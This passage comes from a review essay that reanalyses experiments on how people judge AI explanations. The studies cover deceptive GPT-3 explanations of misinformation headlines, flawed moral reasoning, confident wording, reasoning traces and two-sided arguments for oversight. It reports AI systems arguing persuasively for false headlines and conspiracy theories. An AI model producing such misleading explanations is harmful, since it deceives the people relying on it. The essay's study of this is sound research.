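| Wrong verdict, true headline | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.36 | 2.49 |

For example, 4 of the 11 misleading explanations of false headlines were valid. The 7 invalid ones averaged 2.35, so the valid ones must have averaged about 3.15 for all 11 to average 2.64. Combining the valid ones with the verdict-only trials, which averaged 2.39 and were more than twice as numerous, gives an average of 2.60, close to the paper's figure of 2.58.

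A trial without an explanation could easily be miscounted as valid, because the analysis used 0 for valid explanations and 1 for invalid ones, and the trial's blank code could become a 0.

The match is close in three rows, but the first row is off by 0.06. Splitting the same trials into two groups could not produce that row, because both of its averages are higher than the overall average of about 1.64. There may therefore be a second error or some other difference between the analyses. Verdict-only trials might instead have been given the code of the explanation written for the same headline and verdict, but that fits the third row much worse. It would put 36% of the trials in the valid group, while counting all verdict-only trials as valid would put 68% there, and the averages imply about 73%.

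This is still an inference from published averages. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues provide the processed ratings and analysis code in the study's public repository, *deceptive-ai*, so anyone can check it.

If the inference is right, the published analysis understates the effect of validity. Valid misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines to about 3.15, just past the middle of the scale, and invalid ones left it at 2.35, a gap of 0.80 that is more than three times the published one. For true headlines, valid misleading explanations would have lowered belief to about 2.29, compared with 2.46 for invalid ones. Invalid explanations would be less persuasive for both kinds of headline, though the difference for true headlines is small.

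The paper contains other mistakes that make a reanalysis worthwhile. The 0.31 above appears as −0.31 in the text, and some of the trust figures in the text don't match the table. One trivia column, supposedly of belief ratings, has a baseline of 0.35 on a scale that starts at 1. These may be transcription errors that don't affect the main results, but that is hard to confirm without rerunning the code.

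### Different headlines and different degrees of relevance

Even a corrected analysis would not isolate the effect of logical validity, because each headline had only one misleading explanation. The researchers could not randomly give some readers a valid version and others an invalid one, and instead compared four false headlines with seven others.

The four with valid explanations include claims that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook and that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. The other seven include claims that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay and that the Biden administration had begged Donald Trump for nuclear command codes. People may have found the first four easier to believe before they read any explanation. The regression doesn't adjust for this, because it uses only the final ratings.

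The public data could help here too, because people in the verdict-only group rated the same headlines. If they also believed the first four more than the other seven, the explanations can't have caused that part of the difference. The ratings given before feedback could provide a second check.

The codes themselves are also a problem. At least three of the four "valid" explanations fail the stricter of the paper's two definitions of validity:

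- The headline said that Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook. The explanation says only that he had offered to buy it.
- The headline said that Vladimir Putin had bombed a villa owned by Joe Biden in Ukraine. According to the explanation, bombs hit a highway that runs past the village where Biden has a villa.
- The headline said that someone had accused Putin of beheading bioweapon engineers. In the explanation, the government in Kyiv accuses pro-Russian forces of beheading engineers, without mentioning Putin or bioweapons.

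All three concern the events in the headline, but several of the invalid explanations don't. To support a headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, GPT-3 gave a supposed quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. For a claim that Covid vaccines harm unvaccinated people, it gave a remark about measles. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which summarises the study, describes logically invalid explanations as ones that "were unrelated to the news title".

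The experiment therefore compares relevant with irrelevant explanations more than it compares valid with invalid arguments. A reader doesn't need to know any logic to see that a quotation about Hillary Clinton is a strange reason to believe that Michelle Obama wants a divorce. The experiment can't show whether people would also notice a subtler gap, such as the one between a bombed highway and a bombed villa.

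The result also cannot show that readers noticed the flaws. Their belief may have stayed low because they spotted a bad inference, or because they learned nothing new about the headline. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, and the same group has tested AI systems that ask readers questions about the reasoning. But if an irrelevant explanation already has no effect, it is unclear how much this teaching would add. It might help more with flaws that people currently miss.

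In a better experiment, researchers would write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline and verdict, make them equally relevant, and show each reader one at random. They would also ask readers whether the reasons support the verdict, to learn whether those who weren't persuaded by the invalid explanation had noticed its flaw.

### Support for the verdict and truth of the premises

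The experiment varied whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation was valid, but no condition changed only the truth of the premises. The 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues attempts to separate support from truth after the fact. The published paper describes the method but leaves out the results.

The researchers used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to split the explanations into individual claims. For each claim, GPT-4 estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely people were to think it was true and how likely they were to think it supported the verdict. The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted belief after 3,023 misleading explanations of headlines.

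For false headlines, an explanation with the highest possible support score was associated with 1.26 points more belief than one with the lowest (p < 0.001). The truth score had no significant effect, and its estimate (−0.79) was opposite to the expected direction. This pattern is consistent with readers of misleading explanations being more sensitive to whether a reason fits the verdict than to whether it is true.

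Better support for the wrong verdict should make people believe a true headline less, but it lowered belief by only 0.10 points. The preprint quotes a coefficient of −1.36 as evidence for the expected effect. That coefficient is again the difference between the effects for true and false headlines. The effect for false headlines was 1.26, so the effect for true ones was 1.26 − 1.36, or −0.10. In trivia, the effects of support were 0.73 for false statements and −0.30 for true ones, both in the expected direction.

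The analysis is only weak evidence. The result for false headlines depends on 11 explanations, and GPT-4 scored the explanations rather than the readers. It may have given higher scores for support when a headline was already plausible, and people would have believed those headlines more whatever the explanation said. The study also can't show how readers would respond to a premise they knew to be false, since they probably couldn't judge many of the premises.

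### Reflection, trust and knowledge

People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are usually better at telling true news from false, but in this experiment they were not significantly more resistant to the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system that looks like a fact-checker, in which case reflection would make little difference. But the test had only three questions, and the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also don't report whether more reflective people were more sensitive to invalid explanations, which would be a better test of the idea that readers notice bad logic.

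Trust in the AI made a clearer difference. For each standard deviation increase in trust, belief in false headlines that the AI had called true was about a third of a point higher. This difference was nearly the same with and without explanations, so trust seems to affect how people respond to the AI's verdict rather than to its reasons. However, participants answered the trust questions last, so some may have come to trust the AI because they found it convincing.

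The findings on knowledge are easy to misread. Participants rated their own knowledge of each topic, and the paper reports that higher ratings went with more belief in false headlines after misleading explanations (β = 0.18, p = 0.02). It suggests that overconfident people may be more susceptible. But the 0.18 is another interaction, and the other coefficients change the picture:

| Self-rated knowledge | Wrong verdict only | Wrong verdict, explained | Difference |
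|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 2.58 | 2.70 | 0.12 |
| One standard deviation above average | 2.26 | 2.60 | 0.34 |

The misleading explanation had a bigger effect on people who thought they knew more, but they still believed the false headline slightly less than others did. It seems to have removed most of the advantage that knowledge gave them against a wrong verdict. People rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation might also have made some of them feel more knowledgeable.

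### Comparison with belief bias

In the syllogism experiments, validity had a larger effect when people disbelieved the conclusion. The headline results look similar at first. Validity had its largest effect when the AI called a false headline true, which was the hardest verdict to believe because people's initial belief in those headlines was about 2.0. Their initial belief in the true headlines was between 3.2 and 3.3, only slightly inclined towards belief, so a verdict of "false" would have been less surprising, and validity had little effect on how they responded to it.

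Selective scrutiny would explain this, if readers looked closely at the AI's reasons mainly when they doubted its verdict.

The result may also have more ordinary causes. When an honest explanation calls a false headline false, belief can fall by only about 1 point, so validity can make little difference. The four headlines with valid misleading explanations may simply have been more believable. The comparison also depends on a difference between true and false headlines that was not significant.

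The tasks also differ in that people judging headlines didn't have to assume the premises were true. An effect of validity on their answers could therefore come from judging the logic, doubting the premises, or finding the explanation irrelevant.

### Earlier and later experiments

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (2022), a smaller experiment by the same group, concluded that the two kinds of system were equally convincing, whereas the later work claims a difference. According to the abstract on MIT Media Lab's page *deceptive ai systems*, 128 people made 1,792 judgements of 14 headlines. The explanations again came from GPT-3, but some participants were told that a human fact-checker had written them. With so few people and headlines, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between honest and misleading explanations, so the two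 results don't necessarily conflict.

The 2025 experiment appears to have had no direct replication as of October 2026. The lack of replication matters most for the finding about validity, which depends on the fewest headlines and on an analysis that may contain an error. The finding that misleading explanations can change beliefs has more support from later work.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares language models with people who had an incentive to persuade, in two studies that used Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek v3. The AI's advantage over humans was more consistent across the studies when the aim was to lead participants to a wrong answer than when it was to lead them to the correct one, where the result depended on the model. Both models are much newer than GPT-3, so AI's ability to argue for wrong answers is not limited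 to older systems.

Newer models may also write fewer irrelevant explanations than GPT-3 did. If relevance accounts for much of the 2025 result, the average misleading explanation could then be more persuasive, because readers would have fewer flaws to notice. Participants in the 2025 study saw a system that was wrong half the time, and they might have believed a more reliable one more readily, whatever reasons it gave.

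*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) considers whether truth gives an argument an advantage in conversations with a chatbot. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so they should be easier for a model to defend. But a model can also invent evidence, which may persuade people who can't check it. In the study, the chatbots did increase belief in conspiracy theories. This result concerns the truth of the claims a model argues for, so it doesn't show how flaws in the model's logic affect belief.

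## Flawed reasoning attached to an acceptable answer

Some experiments ask readers whether they noticed anything wrong with the AI's explanations, which Danry and colleagues did not do. Two of them also give readers an answer they would probably accept anyway and put flaws only in the reasoning, so we can see whether people who like an answer still care about the reasons for it.

### Moral judgements with damaged reasoning

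Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 800 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of an everyday situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the AI's verdict. The situations came from a collection that labels each one according to the majority view. A verdict counts as "right" if it matches the label, so "right" here is closer to "widely accepted" than to "true".

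GPT-4 wrote reasoning for right and wrong verdicts. The researchers left some of it "clean" and put one of three kinds of error into the rest. As an invented example, suppose a photo shows a supermarket trolley in a parking space for disabled drivers. The AI calls this unacceptable because the trolley keeps out people who need the space. The errors might look like this:

- **Omission:** The reasoning never mentions that the space is for disabled drivers.
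- **Contradiction:** One step says that the trolley blocks the space, and a later one says that drivers can still park there.
- **Invented detail:** The reasoning describes a wheelchair user waiting for the space, but the photo shows nobody.

An invented detail is a false premise, and an omission usually leaves the inference invalid as written. Contradictions are harder to classify. If two premises contradict each other, they can't both be true, so the premises can never all be true while the conclusion is false. That makes the argument valid by definition, though it can never be sound. But Park and colleagues also use "contradiction" for a conclusion that the earlier steps don't support, which makes the inference invalid.

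Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. The researchers aimed for 100 people in each row of this table:

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
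| Right | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Wrong | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was right, an omission in the reasoning lowered trust by 0.73 points, a contradiction by 1.35 and an invented detail by 1.43. A wrong verdict lowered trust more, by 2.48 points, even when the reasoning had none of these flaws. Park and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that people kept relying on the AI despite flawed reasoning. Trust after an omission was 3.72, which is below the middle of the scale, but they describe it as high.

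Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, but some may not have been errors. If the photo clearly shows a disabled parking sign, the AI has little need to mention it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state.

People noticed invented details about as often as contradictions, probably because they could check the details against the photo. A reader who doesn't know how many elevators the Empire State Building has can't check a false figure this way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false premises are generally easier to notice than gaps in the logic.

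Park and colleagues also looked for these errors in the reasoning of six AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Omissions were the most common error in the closed models, appearing in 36–42% of explanations, while the open models produced more contradictions and invented details. A later check with GPT-5.2 found errors in 19–26% of explanations, depending on the instructions. These rates are approximate because AI models did the classifying, and two of the rates, 19% and 23%, are impossible with the 50 explanations the paper lists for each set of instructions.

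### Fewer reported errors when the verdict is right

Readers reported each kind of error less often when the verdict was right. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But readers also reported errors less often in reasoning that had none, 4% when the verdict was right against 27% when it was wrong. A right verdict may therefore have made them less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

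The sensitivity measure from the syllogism research, d′, distinguishes between these possibilities. A reported error counts as a hit if the reasoning is damaged and as a false alarm if it is clean.

| Error | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 1.8 | 1.4 |

On these figures, people were no worse, and may have been better, at telling damaged reasoning from clean reasoning when the verdict was right. The right verdict mainly made them less willing to report an error, much as believable conclusions make people more willing to say "valid". In practice, people miss more errors but also report fewer that aren't there.

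The apparent improvement in sensitivity depends on a few responses. The 4% is about four people, and if eight had reported an error instead, the advantage for contradictions and invented details would disappear.

The 27% may also include readers who were right to object. Even the "clean" reasoning for a wrong verdict must have contained a false premise or a weak inference, assuming the majority's moral view was correct. If some of those readers found a real fault, the table understates sensitivity for wrong verdicts. The figures give little support to the idea that agreeing with a verdict makes people worse at judging the reasoning, but they don't settle the question.

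### Why agreement predicted trust

Agreement and trust ratings were closely correlated (0.82). This is partly because the figure combines right and wrong verdicts, and a wrong verdict lowered both ratings. But the correlation was still 0.72 among people who saw right verdicts and 0.64 among those who saw wrong ones.

Agreement could predict trust even if everyone read the reasoning carefully, because somebody who thinks the AI has just made a bad moral judgement has a good reason not to let it make similar ones unsupervised. People who tend to give high ratings would also strengthen the correlation, since both questions used the same scale.

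Reporting an error was also related to trust, but less strongly. For right verdicts, reporting an error had a correlation of −0.41 with trust and −0.15 with agreement. If these are ordinary correlations across all four kinds of reasoning, people who reported an error were about 0.9 standard deviations lower on trust than those who didn't, but only 0.3 lower on agreement. For wrong verdicts, the gaps were about 0.9 for trust and 0.4 for agreement.

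People who reported an error trusted the system much less but agreed with its verdict only slightly less. That is reasonable when the verdict is right, because a bad argument for a moral judgement doesn't make the judgement wrong.

Park and colleagues assigned the verdicts and errors at random, so we can attribute the average fall in trust after a contradiction to the contradiction. They couldn't assign whether readers agreed with the verdict or noticed the error, so we can't tell what causes the relationships involving either. Readers who agree may read less carefully, but finding an error may also make them agree less. A glaring error is also both easier to notice and more damaging to trust. Pointing out the error to a random half of the readers would show how much noticing it changes their trust.

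### A false step towards a correct fact

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, used factual questions instead of moral ones. They showed 68 people from Prolific six questions each, along with an AI's answers and the reasoning displayed with them (the "rationales"). Half of the rationales were incorrect.

"Incorrect" here described the rationale, not the answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answered no. The incorrect rationale began with the claim that Miami is in California, but then placed it on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast. The first claim is false and conflicts with the second. A reader can cross it out and still have a good argument for the answer.

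Sun and colleagues describe the flaws as "logical or factual" but don't report separate results for the two kinds, so their study can't be used to compare false premises with bad inferences.

The researchers also varied whether the rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither.

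| | Correct rationale | Incorrect rationale | Certain | No sentence | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 4.09 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.64 | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Accepted the answer | 94% | 86% | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.77 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

A flaw in the rationale significantly lowered all four measures. Even so, people accepted the answer, which was correct, 86% of the time. Sun and colleagues had avoided specialist topics, so many participants probably knew where Miami was without reading the rationale. People who didn't know the answer might have reacted more strongly to the flaw or missed it.

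In their written comments, several participants described checking the steps and losing trust when they found a mistake. One said that a mismatch between the reasoning and a better-looking answer "made me more wary". The researchers asked all participants whether the rationale seemed correct and consistent with the answer, but didn't report the results in the paper. Without those results, we can't tell whether the people who accepted an answer with a flawed rationale missed the flaw or decided it didn't matter.

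The third factor Sun and colleagues varied was whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a short delay, or only when the person pressed a button. This made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people per group, the study could have detected only a fairly large effect. The paper also doesn't report how many people in the button group opened the rationale.

Sun and colleagues write that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but their experiment had no condition without a rationale. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people submitted the AI's answer more often when it came with an explanation than when it didn't, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong and came with an explanation but no sources, only 17.2% of people's own answers were correct.

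### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also presented each piece of reasoning in three tones. The confident version added words such as "definitely" and "clearly", the cautious version added "might" and "perhaps", and the neutral version kept the original wording. The content was otherwise the same.

| Verdict | Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
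| Right | Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Right | Cautious | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
| Wrong | Neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Wrong | Confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Wrong | Cautious | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error by 7 percentage points when the verdict was right and 10 when it was wrong, but it hardly changed agreement or trust. Cautious wording had little effect on any measure. The paper concludes that confident tones "inflate reliance" and that cautious ones lead to better-calibrated judgements, but these averages support neither claim.

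Park and colleagues describe the lower detection rates as averages over the three kinds of error, but the numbers fit only if they also include clean reasoning. For right verdicts, the four detection rates in the first table average 35%, as do the rates for the three tones here. Without the clean reasoning, the average would be 46%. Confident wording might therefore have made people less willing to report an error in anything they read, including reasoning that had none.

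In a separate breakdown, confident wording lowered detection of all three kinds of error, especially omissions. To know whether it made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, we would have to compare this drop with its effect on judgements of clean reasoning alone.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. If the 800 people were evenly divided, about 133 saw each combination of tone and verdict, and the standard error of each difference is about 6 points. The two differences together are more convincing than either alone, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

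In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, expressed certainty did affect trust. One reason may be that a sentence about how sure the AI is gives the reader a direct claim about its reliability, while "clearly" in the middle of an argument is easy to skip. Participants also saw all three versions across six questions, so a hesitant answer could stand out from the others, whereas Park and colleagues showed each person only one version.

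Trusting an AI more when it sounds confident is reasonable if the AI is right more often when it sounds that way. In both experiments, though, tone was unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, and participants had no way of knowing this. The tone of real models may not be much more informative. Park and colleagues found that 23–36% of the six models' outputs contained words expressing certainty, and only 4–9% contained words expressing doubt.

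### Good reasoning with the wrong conclusion

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested the reverse case by attaching wrong conclusions to reasoning they had left intact. They gave 24 people 15 items based on the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used test of critical thinking. For each item, GPT-5 had written a short analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the response was correct. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven of the 15 responses.

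One item concerns a statement that freedom of speech is important in modern society. The question is whether the statement has to assume that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 concluded that the assumption isn't necessary because the statement makes no claim about history. If a planted error had changed the last line of GPT-5's explanation to "yes, it is necessary", a reader could have caught it by comparing that line with the reasoning before it.

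Many participants missed such errors. The table shows Friedman and colleagues' estimates of the probability that participants accepted correct and incorrect responses, along with d′ calculated from those estimates. The researchers divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length.

| Length | Accepted correct responses | Accepted incorrect responses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
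| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.3 |

Readers accepted incorrect short responses about as often as correct ones. They did best with medium-length responses, which Friedman and colleagues suggest may be a "sweet spot".

The evidence for a best length is weak. There were only seven incorrect responses across the three length groups, or two or three per group, so one especially obvious error could produce the whole advantage. The researchers didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same response, so some items may have been easier for reasons other than length. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between people, although each person answered all 15. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the paper's intervals, which are already wide (36% to 71% for spotting an error in a medium-length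 response).

The low detection rates are more interesting than the effect of length, but they also have an innocent explanation. The question "Is the LLM's response correct?" is ambiguous when the analysis is right and the last line is wrong. Some participants clearly saw the problem, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A person could notice this and still call the response correct because most of it was. Others may have found the items too hard to judge, and no group answered them without AI.

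### Which steps the answer depends on

A reader who finds a bad step has to decide whether it matters. This is easy in the Miami example, because the argument works without the mention of California. It can be much harder in a long reasoning trace. The reader might want to know whether the conclusion still follows without the step, which is a question about the argument. They might also want to know whether the model would have written the same thing without it, which is a question about faithfulness.

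Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested the second. They took reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one.

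Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a given later sentence if it were removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

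People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is worse than guessing, so they must have consistently misunderstood how that model's text worked.

In one example, a problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the whole problem, including the 60 metres, and most people would naturally choose it. The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started the next one with "So first, maybe I should find".

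The model didn't need the restatement, because the distance was still available to the model in the original problem. Choosing the restatement would be a good answer if the question were which of the four options supports the claim about 60 metres, since it is the only one that does.

The test is also rather strict about what counts as a change. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later, so removing the remark would have affected only the order. Levy and colleagues also couldn't test the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write it again if they removed it. Many of the closest logical links in a trace are probably between neighbouring sentences.

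Given this result, a reader who finds a mistake in a trace should be careful about saying whether it caused the answer. The result doesn't show that people are bad at judging whether the steps support the answer.

### Missing a flaw or setting it aside

A reader who trusts an answer with flawed reasoning may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and trusted the answer anyway. The two cases need different remedies, since pointing out the flaw would help only readers who missed it.

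Readers often miss flaws in the reasoning behind an acceptable answer. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 69% of readers reported no error when the verdict was right but the explanation left something out, and nearly half reported none when the explanation contained a contradiction or an invented detail. More readers may have missed the error, because they had to say only whether there was one, not what it was. Some who answered yes may have objected to something else, as those who reported errors in reasoning without any must have done.

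Park and colleagues also counted the people who missed an error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. When the verdict was right, 42% of readers did both after an omission, 11% after a contradiction and 9% after an invented detail.

These percentages don't fit the other results very well. According to the first table, 49% of readers missed the invented details in reasoning for right verdicts. If only 9% missed them and gave a high rating, another 40% missed them and rated their agreement at 4 or below, so the average for everyone who missed the error was at most 4.55. For the overall average to reach 4.68, readers who noticed the error must have agreed with the verdict more than those who missed it. The confidence intervals look wrong too, since the one for omissions would need about 260 people and the researchers aimed for 100. Omissions may well be the errors that people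 most often miss and then trust, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

There is much less evidence that people notice a flaw and trust the system anyway. When the reasoning for a wrong verdict contained a contradiction, average trust was 1.55 on a scale that starts at 1, so at most 14% of readers could have given a rating of 5 or more, whether or not they noticed the error. When the verdict was right, average trust was too high to rule out in the same way that readers noticed the flaw and still trusted the system, but those who reported an error trusted it clearly less.

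People seem to disregard the flaw when they judge the verdict. When the verdict was right, those who reported an error in the reasoning agreed with the verdict nearly as much as those who didn't. This would be a failure if the flawed explanation were their only reason to believe the answer, but in these experiments people often had their own reasons, because they could judge the moral situation themselves or already knew where Miami was.

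## What helps readers who cannot check the answer

Readers who know where Miami is can ignore a bad explanation of why it isn't on the West Coast. Someone who has no idea whether an AI's answer is right has little besides the explanation to go on. Several recent experiments test whether explanations help these readers. An explanation helps if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to accept them.

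### Exam problems that readers cannot solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates physics, chemistry and maths problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Half of the answers were right.

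The answers came from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against the answer

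Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Guessing would give a false trust of about 50%, because half of the answers were wrong. The table also gives d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates. Accepting a right answer counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | d′ | c |
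|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper also reports recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). For the full trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people would have accepted 76 right answers and 55 wrong ones (76 ÷ 0.579 ≈ 131 accepted in total). The table gives 54% rather than 55%, probably because the two analyses include different numbers of responses. Calculated from recall and precision, d′ is 0.19 for the answer alone, 0.46 for the one-sided explanation, 0.32 for the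 summary, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.57 for the full trace.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation (d′ was about the same on either calculation). Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations were "persuasive but not informative". The summary also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although the paper says only the two-sided explanation did both.

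The two-sided explanation differed from the trace mainly in response bias, or how willing people were to accept an answer. People who saw arguments on both sides were about as willing as people who saw no explanation, while those who saw a trace or a one-sided explanation were more willing.

All of these differences could be due to chance. The largest difference in the table is 0.42, and the difference between two d′ values would have a standard error of about 0.26 even if every judgement were independent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these results. So the experiment can't show that any of the explanations improved discrimination, let alone that only one did.

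Whether accepting answers more readily harms readers depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, people judged about 60% of the answers correctly with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation. If they accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

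Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| | Answer alone | One-sided | Summary | Full trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might find it | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
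| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

The bottom row matters most for readers who can't check the answer. In that row, the full trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, at 43.9% compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation. People given a one-sided explanation did about as well as if they had guessed. The two-sided explanation did best only among people who thought they might find the solution. These comparisons are even less certain than the overall ones, because each group made only some of the roughly 200 judgements in its condition.

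A raw trace often includes false starts and changes of mind, so readers may notice signs of trouble without following the physics. The helpfulness ratings fit this idea. Readers said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided explanation. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. The paper's figures imply that 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. An "unhelpful" rating was therefore a slight sign that the answer was wrong, but readers reacted to unhelpful traces much more strongly than this difference justified. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

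### Arguments for both answers

If an AI argues for two incompatible answers, at least one of the arguments must have a false premise or an invalid inference. A reader who finds an invalid inference in only one has some reason to prefer the other, even without knowing the subject. But if both arguments are valid, checking the logic doesn't help the reader choose between them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help in *Confirmation bias*, a study of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They gave 192 people from Prolific four two-choice questions each. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Half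 of them read a model's arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot.

The researchers told everyone that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

People who read both arguments got 73% of their answers right, compared with 69% for those who didn't. Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from the arguments, and neither group did better than the model, which got 75% right.

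Reading both arguments made people defer to the model less. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. If the two groups did equally well when the model was right, the overall accuracy difference of 4 points implies a difference of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong.

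It is unclear whether this group became better at recognising wrong answers or only more sceptical. Greater scepticism should have made them less accurate when the model was right, and Recchia and colleagues didn't find this. But better judgement should have moved them much further towards right answers than wrong ones. Both groups did move further towards right answers, but the arguments didn't significantly increase the difference (p = 0.48).

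The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between those probabilities and the actual outcomes, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). The group without the arguments was more confident in the model, which was usually right. Two-sided explanations may therefore make readers' probabilities less accurate when an AI is reliable, even if they help readers catch some of its mistakes.

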